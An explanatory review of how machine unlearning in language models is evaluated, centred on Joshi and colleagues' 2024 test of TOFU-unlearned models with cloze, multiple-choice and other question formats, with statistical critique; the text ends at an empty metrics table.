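# Testing unlearned language models by changing the question format (Joshi et al. 2024)

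## How unlearning is tested on fictitious authors

A language model can seem to have forgotten a fact when asked about it one way, but still produce it when asked another way. *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations* (Joshi et al. 2024) reported this for models that had supposedly forgotten a set of invented authors. The models were asked about the same facts in five new formats, including multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank.

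Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. Demand for it comes partly from privacy law. Article 17 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". Erasing data from an ordinary database means deleting rows, but a language model has no rows to delete and may still be able to recite the data. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, extends the right to the model itself as well as its training data, unless the model counts as anonymous. Copyright is another motive. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) singles out a third motive for language models, which is removing harmful capabilities, such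 as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

### Why retraining is the standard

Training a new model from scratch without the unwanted data plainly works, because the new model cannot have learned anything from data it was not trained on. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report for the European Data Protection Board, accepts this as an effective way to honour an erasure request, but adds that it is very expensive for large models, especially when many requests come in. Retraining also requires the developer to still have the training data. CNIL's guidance allows a company to argue that retraining would be disproportionate because of the expense.

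Shrishak describes a method that takes less computation than full retraining. The developer splits the training data into separate shards beforehand, so that a deletion request requires retraining only on the shard that held the data. Because this has to be planned before training, most unlearning research on language models goes into approximate methods, which adjust the weights of the finished model with a small fraction of the computation that retraining takes. Shrishak objects that approximate methods lack strong guarantees. Testing therefore matters so much because the model's behavior is the only evidence that the data are gone, whereas with retraining the procedure itself is the evidence.

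The natural way to test unlearning is to compare the unlearned model with one trained without the data. Training that second model is too expensive when the first is a commercial language model, so researchers made the problem small enough that they could train both.

### The TOFU benchmark

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors for the benchmark *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning). GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each author, 4,000 in all. In one pair, the question is what genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. The forget set, the data the model should forget, covers 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people, with 40, 200 or 400 questions). The other authors make up the retain set, which the model should still know.

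In a trial run, Maini and colleagues gave GPT-4 a loose prompt to invent 50 authors. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles were full of words like "echoes" and "whispers". A model could have guessed such details without learning them, so they fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and seeded the titles with words from real books.

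Because the authors are fictitious, they appear nowhere in the original training data. The pretrained model (the model before it is trained on any facts about them) therefore has no information about them, and the experimenter controls the only source of those facts. With a real person, nobody can say how many web pages in the training data mention them, or which of a model's answers rest on which page. The experimenter adds the facts about the fictitious authors through fine-tuning, a short round of additional training on the 4,000 pairs. Unlearning starts from the resulting fine-tuned model.

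The second benefit is that the ideal comparison becomes practical. Instead of repeating the original training, the experimenter fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the retain set alone. This retain-only model has never been trained on the authors in the forget set, and it is the usual standard for perfect forgetting on TOFU. The drawback is that the setup differs from real deletion requests, which mostly concern facts learned in pretraining.

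Maini and colleagues used two fairly small models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. To check that fine-tuning had worked, they used ROUGE, a family of scores for the word overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. Their variant finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, even with other words in between, and divides its length by the number of words in the reference answer. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.36 to 0.98 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.44 to 0.87 for Phi-1.5.

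A model with no knowledge of the authors still scores 0.36 or 0.44 because the reference answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question. The reference for the question above is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", which has ten words. A model that gave the same sentence but ended it with "Romance" would match eight of the ten and score 0.8, despite getting the genre wrong. A ROUGE score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a model with no knowledge of the authors would score, and unlearning should not aim for a score of zero.

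Partly for such reasons TOFU has a second measure, forget quality. It starts from a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question $q$ there is a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer, and a set $A$ of five false answers $\hat a$ in a similar form ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance"). The truth ratio compares the probabilities that the model assigns to them:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

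The exponents correct for answer length. The ratio is low when the model still gives the false answers in the numerator much less probability than the true answer in the denominator. A low ratio can therefore expose a model that no longer outputs the true answer but still assigns it a higher probability.

The next step is to compute the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain-only model, which gives two distributions. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the widest vertical gap between their cumulative curves and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that wide if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. A high value is good because it means the test does not distinguish the unlearned model from one never trained on the fictitious authors. *Co-LMLM* (2026) gives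 the common threshold for a pass, 0.05.

Maini and colleagues checked the measure on cases where they knew the right result. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the retain-only model on the 10 percent forget set gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Comparing retain-only models fine-tuned on 90, 95 and 99 percent of the data, on authors that none of them had seen, gave p-values from 0.77 to 0.99. Both results were as expected. A pass is weaker evidence when the forget set is small, because it takes a larger gap between the curves to fail a model. By the paper's formula, the gap must exceed about 0.10 with 400 questions and about 0.30 with 40.

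A ruined model that produces gibberish may still pass the forget quality test by giving true and false answers about the same probability. Maini and colleagues therefore always report forget quality alongside model utility, which combines nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. They use the harmonic mean so that one very bad score greatly lowers the result.

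### Three ways to unlearn

The three methods that Joshi and colleagues later tested all come from the TOFU paper, and all of them reuse the ordinary training loss. For a pair $x$ made up of a question $q$ and an answer $a$, the loss of a model with weights $w$ is

$$\ell(x,w) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \log P_w(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Here $a_i$ is the $i$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, and $a_{<i}$ is the tokens before it. The loss is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability. $L(S,w)$ is the average loss over a set $S$, where $S_F$ is the forget set and $S_R$ is the retain set. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps to reduce $L$ over all the authors.

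Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set. It minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}} = -L(S_F, w)$$

which is the same as making the loss on the forget set as large as possible. Each step moves the weights in the direction that makes the correct answers less probable. There are two obvious troubles. The loss has no ceiling: it is 0.7 for a token with probability one half and 9.2 for a token with probability one in ten thousand, and it keeps growing as the probability shrinks, so the method has no natural stopping point. And nothing in the formula protects the rest of what the model knows.

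Gradient difference adds a term for that protection:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)$$

The first term raises the loss on the authors to be forgotten, and the second lowers it on the authors to be kept, as in normal training. For every forget example, the procedure draws one retain example at random, which keeps the compute proportional to the size of the forget set. Maini and colleagues insisted on this limit because a real deletion request covers a tiny part of the training data, and unlearning is pointless if it takes as much compute as retraining.

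The last of the three, KL minimisation, keeps the same forgetting term and holds the model in place by other means. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero when they are identical. The method minimises

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \underset{s,\, i}{\text{mean}}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid s_{<i}) \,\|\, P_w(\cdot \mid s_{<i})\big) - L(S_F, w)$$

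The mean runs over the texts $s$ in the retain set and the positions $i$ in each text. $P_{\text{orig}}$ denotes the fine-tuned model's predictions before unlearning, and $P_w$ denotes the current model's predictions. At each position, both models assign a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. KL minimisation therefore trains the model to keep its earlier predictions about the retained authors, even wrong ones, whereas gradient difference trains it to give the right answers.

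None of these methods worked well. The TOFU paper also tried a fourth, training the model to reply that it does not know, which did no better. On the 1 percent forget set, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. On the larger sets some did, but with severe losses of utility. After two rounds of KL minimisation, Llama-2-7B ended an answer about one author's career by repeating the word "running". Unlearning also damaged neighbouring knowledge. When gradient difference was used to remove 5 percent of the authors from Llama-2-7B, ROUGE fell sharply on the retained fictitious authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts.

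These baselines date from January 2024, and better methods have followed. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) put eight methods and ten metrics into one framework, and *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) audited all 398 unlearned models produced with it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the TOFU benchmark, reporting ROUGE and forget quality for the same two models.

The forgetting term in each of the three losses contains only the original questions and answers. Gradient ascent makes "Historical Fiction" unlikely after one particular question about Carmen Montenegro, but the loss does not control whether the same words also become unlikely as option B in a list. TOFU's own metrics would not reveal this, since the truth ratio uses reworded answers but keeps the original question. Maini and colleagues warned that methods which change a model's output only around a particular query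 would create "a false promise of unlearning".

### What was already suspected in 2024

Within weeks, in February 2024, Lynch and colleagues found evidence for the worry. They ran eight tests on a version of Llama-2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich had measured success with a "familiarity" score, for which GPT-4 judged how well the model continued Harry Potter passages, and the score had fallen by 77 percent. But on trivia questions with two answer choices, the unlearned model did almost as well as the original, and on short-answer questions it did slightly better. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score overstated the method's success, because a high score requires words specific to the books, which the method had trained the model to avoid.

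In *Position*, published in October 2024, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) examined unlearning benchmarks rather than a single model. They found that 82 percent of 72 unlearning papers from that year relied on separate lists of questions about what to forget and what to keep. They then made benign changes to the questions. On TOFU, they asked about a forgotten author and a retained author in the same prompt; one method refused to answer either question, and another answered both correctly. On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, they took the harmless questions that a model should still answer and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2". Accuracy fell by 28 percent for a leading unlearning method, while the original model generally improved. Thaker and colleagues also warned that switching from one type of question to another could bring forgotten information back, but they based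 this on earlier work, including that of Lynch and colleagues, and did not test it on TOFU.

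## The 2024 experiment with five new formats

Joshi and colleagues ran that missing test on TOFU in November 2024. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on the fictitious authors, then applied the unlearning methods gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimisation. Both steps used only TOFU's plain questions and answers. They then asked both models for the same facts using the plain questions and five new formats. They released the new items as a dataset called ReLU.

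Joshi and colleagues published scores only for the 5 percent forget set, which has 200 questions about 10 authors. They tested each model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and at every sixth step of unlearning up to step 30, where a step is one update of the weights. Maini and colleagues had unlearned in batches of 32 question-answer pairs for five passes through the forget set. At that batch size, six steps is about one pass, so 30 steps would be the same five passes.

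For the forget set, Joshi and colleagues used the pretrained model, which had never seen any of the authors, as the standard. By that standard, a perfectly unlearned model would get the same score. They describe the retain-only model as the target of unlearning but give no scores for it.

### The six formats

One of the authors the model should forget is Hina Ameen, who writes books about geology. (*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) also uses a question about her from the same 5 percent forget set.) One plain question asks which universities she attended. The reference answer is that she earned her bachelor's degree at the University of Karachi and her master's and doctorate at the University of Cambridge. As in TOFU, the score for plain questions is ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference answer.

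In the multiple-choice version, the same question comes with four options. One names Karachi and Cambridge, and the others name Islamabad and London, Lahore and Oxford, and Peshawar and Manchester. GPT-3.5-turbo shortened the correct answers and wrote three plausible false ones for each question, and the researchers checked by hand that the option labelled as correct matched the original answer. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model's choice is the option letter it gives the highest probability. The score is the share of questions it gets right. Other versions have three or two options.

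The cloze version gives the model the question and most of the answer, up to the point where Ameen obtains her doctorate "in Geology at", and leaves out "the University of Cambridge". The gap comes at the end of the sentence because these models predict text from left to right. In the scoring prompt a marker fills the gap, and the missing words follow after "Answer:". The score is the probability that the model gives to those words, corrected for their number:

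$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sqrt[n]{\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of missing tokens and $P(x_i)$ is the probability of the $i$-th one. If two tokens are missing and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the score is the square root of 0.01, or 0.1. Because a cloze score measures probability rather than the share of correct answers, it can show that the model leans towards the true answer even when the model would have written something else.

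For the analogy format, GPT-3.5-turbo split the answers into a subject, a relation and a fact, such as an author, "birthplace" and a city, and the researchers again checked the results by hand. The prompt contains a few examples that use retained authors, followed by a new pair for the model to complete. If the first author is paired with her birthplace, the right choice for the second author is his birthplace. The wrong options come from other relations. One printed item pairs Catherine Marianne Pfeiffer with "philosophical introspection", and the right match for Maria Estela Gutierrez is "vivid imagery" rather than "Edgar Award" or "suspense genre".

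Forgetting should lower the score to the pretrained level in all these formats, but raise it in the odd-one-out format. Each odd-one-out item lists several statements from the original TOFU answers. All but one come from the same set, either the forget set or the retain set, and the model must pick the exception. A fine-tuned model should do badly because it has learned about all the authors and has no basis for singling one out. Once it has forgotten some of them, a statement about a forgotten author should stand out among statements about familiar ones. Joshi and colleagues took the idea from membership inference, a family of attacks that try to work out whether a piece of data was in a model's training set.

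Unlearning should not change a model's reading comprehension score. The researchers combined the answers about each author into one passage, had GPT-4 rewrite it, and put it in the prompt before the question. The passage about Carmen Montenegro begins with her full name, birthplace and birth year, and the question is who was born in Santiago, Chile, in 1977. A model can answer from the passage whether or not it remembers her. If its score falls after unlearning, either it now avoids the forgotten answers even when they are in the prompt, or unlearning has damaged its ability to read. Some comprehension questions are open-ended and scored with ROUGE, and others are multiple choice.

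### The main example

The clearest case is Llama-2 after 24 steps of gradient difference. The raw scores are hard to compare across formats because they are on different scales. A simple way to put them on one scale is to ask how much of what fine-tuning added is still there after unlearning:

$$\text{remaining share} = \frac{\text{unlearned} - \text{pretrained}}{\text{fine-tuned} - \text{pretrained}}$$

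A remaining share of 100 percent means unlearning changed nothing, and zero means the score is back at the pretrained level. The share was calculated for this report from the published scores and does not appear in the paper.

| Format (200 forget-set items) | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Unlearned, step 24 | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions (ROUGE) | 0.4031 | 0.9262 | 0.4017 | none |
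| Cloze (probability) | 0.0032 | 0.0181 | 0.0154 | 82% |
| Two-option choice (share correct) | 0.720 | 0.810 | 0.755 | 39% |
| Four-option choice (share correct) | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.595 | 8% |
| Analogy (share correct) | 0.370 | 0.405 | 0.370 | none |

This model scores within 0.002 of the pretrained model on plain questions, so testing it only with those would suggest that it had forgotten the ten authors almost completely. On the cloze test, however, it keeps about four fifths of the gain from fine-tuning.

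The multiple-choice and analogy results are much weaker evidence, because fine-tuning had added so few correct answers. On four-option questions, the pretrained model got 118 of 200 right without having seen the authors. Fine-tuning raised that to 130, and unlearning lowered it to 119. With two options, fine-tuning added 18 correct answers, of which 7 remained after unlearning. On analogies it added 7, and none remained. With gains this small, a handful of different answers would greatly change the percentage of the gain that remained.

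The cloze result has a different weakness. Even the fine-tuned Llama-2, which could answer nearly all the plain questions, had an average cloze score below 0.02, so 82 percent is a large share of a small number. Perhaps the scores were low partly because the prompt was unfamiliar, since neither model had been trained to fill gaps in sentences about these authors.

The two formats with their own predictions did not behave as expected. On odd-one-out items, the pretrained model scored 0.225, the fine-tuned model 0.210 and the unlearned model 0.225, while guessing among four options would give 0.25. The rise after unlearning was three questions out of 200, and by step 30 the score had dropped to 0.205. No version of the model could do the task, so these scores don't show whether the model forgot anything.

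Comprehension scores changed when they should have stayed the same. On open questions about the forgotten authors, ROUGE rose from 0.417 to 0.566 with fine-tuning, then fell to 0.513 at step 24 of unlearning. Joshi and colleagues take a similar decline on the retain set as a sign that unlearning hurts comprehension. But on the multiple-choice version, fine-tuning on the fictitious authors did far more harm than unlearning. When given the passage, the pretrained Llama-2 answered 91 percent of questions correctly, the fine-tuned model 71 percent, and the unlearned model 68 percent.

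### How the picture changes with more unlearning

Llama-2 barely changed in the first 12 steps. Most of the change came between steps 18 and 30, so step 24 falls in a period of rapid change. The scores on the retain set also changed.

| Gradient difference, Llama-2 | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Step 18 | Step 24 | Step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, forget set | 0.4031 | 0.9262 | 0.8044 | 0.4017 | 0.1284 |
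| Plain questions, retain set | 0.3971 | 0.9379 | 0.9107 | 0.4234 | 0.1641 |
| Cloze, forget set | 0.0032 | 0.0181 | 0.0174 | 0.0154 | 0.0049 |
| Cloze, retain set | 0.0034 | 0.0134 | 0.0133 | 0.0166 | 0.0130 |

Six more steps largely remove the cloze leak, lowering the score to 0.0049, a remaining share of 11 percent. But by then the score for plain answers has fallen to 0.1284, far below that of a model that knows nothing about the authors. Fluent wrong answers would score higher, so the model must have stopped producing sensible sentences. The score for open comprehension questions also drops sharply, to 0.1705.

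The retain-set rows make the step 24 result look less like forgetting. Judging by plain questions, Llama-2 seems at that checkpoint to have forgotten the other 190 authors as well as the ten, with a remaining share of 5 percent for the 190. Yet its cloze score on those 190 authors is higher than before unlearning. Much of the drop on plain questions must therefore come from the model losing its ability to answer questions in that format, whichever author they are about.

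At step 30, the model looks ruined on plain questions but close to what a developer would want on cloze items, where 11 percent of the gain remains for the forgotten authors and 96 percent for the retained ones. The choice of format therefore affects how much residual knowledge a test finds, and it can also reverse how a developer would rank two checkpoints of the same model.

### The other methods and Phi-1.5

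Joshi and colleagues report the same general pattern for all three methods and both models. One way to check this is to find the checkpoint in each run where the plain-question score is closest to the pretrained level, then look at the cloze score there. The shares below are calculated the same way as before.

| Model and method | Checkpoint | Remaining share, plain questions | Remaining share, cloze |
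|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, gradient ascent | step 24 | −21% | 41% |
| Llama-2, gradient difference | step 24 | 0% | 82% |
| Llama-2, KL minimisation | step 30 | 20% | 104% |
| Phi-1.5, gradient ascent | step 30 | 1% | 21% |
| Phi-1.5, gradient difference | step 18 | 3% | 56% |
| Phi-1.5, KL minimisation | step 24 | −1% | 34% |

More knowledge remains in the cloze format in all six runs. With KL minimisation on Llama-2, the cloze score is even slightly higher after unlearning than before.

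Phi-1.5 is a better test of the cloze result than Llama-2 because its cloze scores are further from zero. Fine-tuning raised them from 0.0566 to 0.2203. After 18 steps of gradient difference, the plain-question score had fallen to 0.4503, close to the pretrained model's 0.4331, while the cloze score was still 0.1489. Scores also declined more gradually than in Llama-2. At step 30, 28 percent of the cloze gain remained, and the plain-question score was 0.3797, slightly below the pretrained level. So the leak in Phi-1.5 is not limited to a single step, and it does not depend on the model having collapsed into gibberish.

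The remaining formats provide almost no evidence for Phi-1.5. Fine-tuning lowered its score on four-option questions from 0.680 to 0.645, and on analogies from 0.345 to 0.270. Because there was no gain for unlearning to remove, the share of the gain left after unlearning is meaningless. Across the two models, the evidence that forgotten facts come back in another format comes mostly from the cloze test, with some support from the two-option questions on Llama-2.

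### Individual answers

In the paper's printed examples, an unlearned Llama-2 answered a plain question about Hina Ameen's universities by misspelling her name, placing her at a "University of the West" and then repeating the word "love" until the answer ended. In the multiple-choice version, it picked Islamabad and London. But when the prompt contained all but the last few words of the answer, the model completed it correctly with "the University of Cambridge".

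This example suggests why the cloze test recovers more. A plain question requires the model to begin the sentence itself, and the unlearned model goes wrong within a few words. The cloze prompt supplies a correct beginning, after which the model can still produce the fact. But the prompt also gives a hint. A doctorate in geology after a degree in Karachi narrows down the possible universities, and Cambridge is a likely guess even for a model that was never trained on facts about Ameen. Comparison with the pretrained model's average score is therefore needed to distinguish memory from guessing, because one correct answer could come from either.

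The format that leaks the answer varies by question. When asked where Ameen was born, the unlearned Llama-2 answered Karachi in plain form and when choosing from four cities, but began to write something like "Lahore" in the cloze version. On a question about her books, it chose the right option in multiple choice but garbled its plain and cloze answers. When asked what year she won a certain medal, it gave a different wrong year in each format (1995 in the plain answer, 2008 in multiple choice and 1978 in the cloze version). The plain answer would still earn a high ROUGE score.

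### What the researchers concluded and proposed

Joshi and colleagues concluded that progress measured in a single format may be unreliable, and that unlearning benchmarks should test several. They acknowledged that they tried only five new formats and three unlearning methods, and that both the learning and the unlearning used one format, plain questions.

That last restriction led to two proposals for further experiments. One is to teach a model facts in one format and unlearn them in another. This is closer to real deletion requests, where the model may have learned a fact from a news article and the developer has to write the training examples to remove it. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu 2025) later tried something similar with facts about real people and found that forgetting carried over poorly to other formats.

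The other proposal is to teach the facts in several formats, such as plain questions and multiple choice, and then allow the unlearning method to use only one of them. A good method should remove the facts from all of them. This would be a harder test than the 2024 experiment, in which the models had never been trained on questions about these authors in the new formats and had to transfer the facts to them. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) examined the related question of whether facts learned in several phrasings are easier or harder to remove than facts learned in one.

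## What the scores can and cannot show

A right answer in a new format is evidence of residual knowledge only if the model would probably have got the question wrong without that knowledge. Joshi and colleagues print some questions that fail this condition, including two about Hina Ameen that someone who had never heard of her would get right. One asks where she was born and offers Tokyo, Rome, Sydney and Karachi. The other asks what makes the writing in her geology books unique. Three of the options call it simplistic, unscientific or purely technical, and one praises its blend of rigor and storytelling.

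### Formats that barely register the facts

Items like these help explain why the pretrained Llama-2 got 59 percent on four-option questions, where blind guessing gives 25. Fine-tuning on the facts themselves added only 6 points, or 12 questions out of 200. That is not much more than sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. For a test with right and wrong answers, the standard error of the score is then

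$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar s\,(1-\bar s)}{n}}$$

where $\bar s$ is the share of right answers and $n$ the number of questions. At 59 percent of 200 questions it is 3.5 points. The error of a difference between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, here 4.8 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain from fine-tuning therefore runs from about −3.5 to +15.5 points. On these figures alone, the four-option test may not detect what fine-tuning taught the model, let alone what unlearning left behind.

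Miller recommends a more precise comparison, based on the difference between the two models' scores on each question. A net gain of 12 questions would be statistically significant if fewer than about 38 had switched between right and wrong, counting both directions, but Joshi and colleagues report only totals. Miller also recommends correcting for related questions, which would increase the uncertainty here. The 200 questions cover only ten people, and a model that can guess one answer about a person can often guess others. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that correcting for such groups tripled the standard error.

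On the retain set, where the same test has 3,799 items, fine-tuning raised the score by 5.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 before any correction for clustering. This is the best evidence on whether the four-option format can detect that a model has learned the facts, and it probably can, but only weakly. If unlearning removed half of the gain on the forget set, the model would answer six fewer questions correctly, which is too few to measure.

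Results on the retain set also cast doubt on the two-option questions. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2's score by 9 points on the forget set but by only 2.2 on the retain set, although the model had learned both sets about equally well, so much of the 9-point gain may be due to chance. The 7 extra correct answers that remained at step 24 of gradient difference amount to 3.5 points, which is less than one standard error.

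Analogies are an even weaker test. On 3,800 retain-set items, fine-tuning slightly lowered Llama-2's score, from 0.428 to 0.420, and clearly lowered Phi-1.5's, from 0.384 to 0.348. Like the odd-one-out items, the analogies cannot show whether knowledge survived.

Only the cloze format remains, and even there Llama-2's scores are weak evidence. During the last six steps of KL minimisation, its cloze score on the retained authors rose from 0.0118 to 0.0178, a third above the fine-tuned model's 0.0134. The model learned no new facts about these authors in those steps, so the score can change by 0.006 without any gain in knowledge. The whole gain from fine-tuning on the forget set was only 0.015. An average of 0.018 over 200 items could also come from three or four items on which the model is nearly certain. Phi-1.5's higher cloze scores are much better evidence.

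### Hints in the cloze prompt

Some cloze prompts contain the answer. In one item, the question is how Ameen's parents influenced her career in geology, and the missing word is "Geology". Comparing scores with those of the pretrained model controls for such hints.

The scores do not rule out that unlearning mainly disrupted how answers begin, as the example of Ameen's universities suggested. The loss functions have no upper limit, so a method can greatly raise the average loss over an answer by making only its opening words extremely improbable, while hardly changing the rest. The cloze prompt in that example has no blank to fill, only the original question and the original answer cut short, so the head start helped the model, not an unfamiliar format.

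The experiment varies both the kind of task and the amount of the answer in the prompt, so the scores cannot show which of them brings a fact back. Either way, a fact that returns once somebody starts the sentence is still in the model, and a person who had asked for its erasure would have good reason to complain. Separating the two effects would require asking the plain question with progressively longer openings of the answer, and comparing the results with a fill-in-the-blank task that reveals just as much of the answer.

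### The missing retain-only model

Fine-tuning taught the models facts about the TOFU authors, but also how TOFU answers are phrased and what tends to be true of these authors. For instance, their parents' jobs often shape their books. A retain-only model would have learned these patterns from the other 190 authors without seeing any facts about the ten. It would probably score higher on the ten than the pretrained model does. If so, some of the apparent residual knowledge is only familiarity with these patterns.

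Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found evidence of such an effect. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the TOFU authors, ten for each, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model then did significantly better on held-out questions, which they say were about different people. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so its original training data could not have included these authors. Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations that let a model apply what it learns about some authors to others, although Maini and colleagues had tried to prevent this by fixing the authors' attributes in advance. But Phi-1.5 is a small model, and part of the improvement may have come from practice at answering multiple-choice questions with a letter.

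How much this matters for the 2024 results depends on the cloze score of a retain-only model, which Joshi and colleagues do not report. After 18 steps of gradient difference, Phi-1.5 kept 56 percent of its cloze gain, measured from the pretrained score of 0.057. If a retain-only model scored 0.10 and the gain were measured from there, the share kept would be 41 percent. It would fall to zero if the retain-only model scored 0.149, which would mean that more than half of the gain from fine-tuning came from familiarity with the genre. That seems unlikely for names, places and titles, but the published scores do not rule it out.

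Feng and colleagues also show that "multiple choice" can refer to two different tests. In letter scoring, which Joshi and colleagues used, the prompt lists the options and the model's answer is the letter with the highest probability. In text scoring, the prompt contains only the question $q$, and the model's answer is the option $a$ whose own words have the highest average log probability:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a \mid q)$$

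They applied both letter and text scoring to models that had unlearned hazardous biology from the WMDP benchmark and then had a little further training on harmless material. Such training is a common way to check whether forgotten knowledge comes back easily. The models tended to regain their original accuracy when scored by letter, but not when scored by text, especially if they had been unlearned with NPO (negative preference optimisation), a more stable method related to gradient ascent. Knowledge also tended to return after fewer examples when the further training used the same format as the unlearning.

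Feng and colleagues draw two principles from this work. "Minimal information injection" means a test should not give the model information it could use in place of its own memory. "Downstream task awareness" means a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing. They recommend that evaluators disclose how much information a test injects and report leakage separately for each format.

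The 2024 experiment follows the second principle well and the first less well. A plain question gives the model little information. A multiple-choice item contains the answer, and the model needs only two bits of information to pick one option out of four, whereas naming one university out of a thousand takes about ten. A cloze item supplies most of a sentence. The two principles conflict here because almost every alternative to the plain question gives the model more information. The sensible response is to keep the formats and, for comparison, give the same hints to the retain-only model, which never learned the facts.

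### Damage to the authors the model should keep

At step 24 of gradient difference, Llama-2 did almost as badly on plain questions about the retained authors as on those about the forgotten authors. Results from a model this broken are arguably weak evidence about forgetting.

Phi-1.5 is a better case. At step 12, under all three methods, it had lost much more on the forgotten authors than on the retained ones. The table gives the remaining shares.

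| Phi-1.5, step 12 | Plain, forget set | Plain, retain set | Cloze, forget set | Cloze, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 33% | 70% | 86% | 96% |
| Gradient difference | 42% | 86% | 90% | 99% |
| KL minimisation | 35% | 72% | 85% | 96% |

With gradient difference, the gap in scores between the authors the model should forget and those it should keep is 44 points on plain questions but 9 points in the cloze format. Unlearning was fairly selective in this case, but most of that selectivity disappears when the prompt supplies the start of the answer. This supports Joshi and colleagues' conclusion more strongly than the Llama-2 result does, because a general breakdown cannot explain it. Still, the new format did not undo an apparent success, because a developer could already have seen from the plain questions that a third or more of the gain remained at step 12.

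### One wording per format

Joshi and colleagues used a single prompt template for each format, and they note that others could run their dataset with several. With only one template per format, a difference in scores between two formats may come from the wording of the templates rather than the formats themselves.

An experiment by Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, shows how large such differences can be. They gave models multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, with "I don't know" as a fifth option, in six templates. One was the standard version, and another added a reminder to choose "I don't know" when unsure. The other four changed a line break and the closing words, put "ONLY" in capitals, used lowercase letters for the options, or labelled them alpha, beta, delta, lambda and mu. They then calculated how much the rate of choosing "I don't know" varied across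 the templates.

For Zephyr-7B, the standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points before unlearning. It was 12.1 after RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activations on the unwanted topic, and 22.7 after RMU followed by training to answer "I don't know". If unlearning itself makes a model more sensitive to wording, the change in its score may depend on which template is used, even if the same one is used before and after unlearning.

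The scores measure how often models chose "I don't know", not how often they were right, and the template with the reminder should raise that rate in any model that follows instructions. The sensitivity to format also doesn't always come from unlearning, since Llama-3-8B had a standard deviation of 23.7 before any unlearning.

Gu and colleagues also found that many models unlearned with gradient ascent or related methods, which include all three of the 2024 methods, chose the fifth option very often. This looked like an admission of ignorance, but the models chose the option about as often after the researchers replaced its text with an irrelevant remark about liking the weather in California. When the researchers shuffled the positions, the rate dropped to about the 20 percent expected from chance. A letter-scored test of such a model may measure its bias toward a position in the list, so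 the options need shuffling as well as rewording.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Most of these doubts are about whether a score separates models that know the facts from models that do not. *OpenUnlearning* tested this for twelve metrics by training 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B, 30 with the facts about 20 TOFU authors and 30 without them. Some of the models given the facts learned them from paraphrased answers or from biographies written in the style of Wikipedia. Some of the others trained on the same questions with wrong answers, or on biographies of real celebrities. A metric that rewards a model for sounding like TOFU would therefore give high scores to some models that know nothing about the 20 authors, which is the worry about the missing retain-only model.

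Faithfulness, the measure of success, is the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen informed model higher than a randomly chosen uninformed one. It is 0.5 for a metric that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

The study also tested robustness on about 400 models, each unlearned with one of eight methods. For each metric, the researchers kept only models that had retained most of their general abilities and that the metric rated as successfully unlearned. They then tried to change that rating in two ways. One was quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision and should not bring back any knowledge. The other was brief training on the forgotten facts. If an unlearned model regains its score faster than a retain-only model gains it from scratch, the metric probably missed knowledge that was still there. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness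 and robustness, so a metric needs to do well on both.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantisation | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
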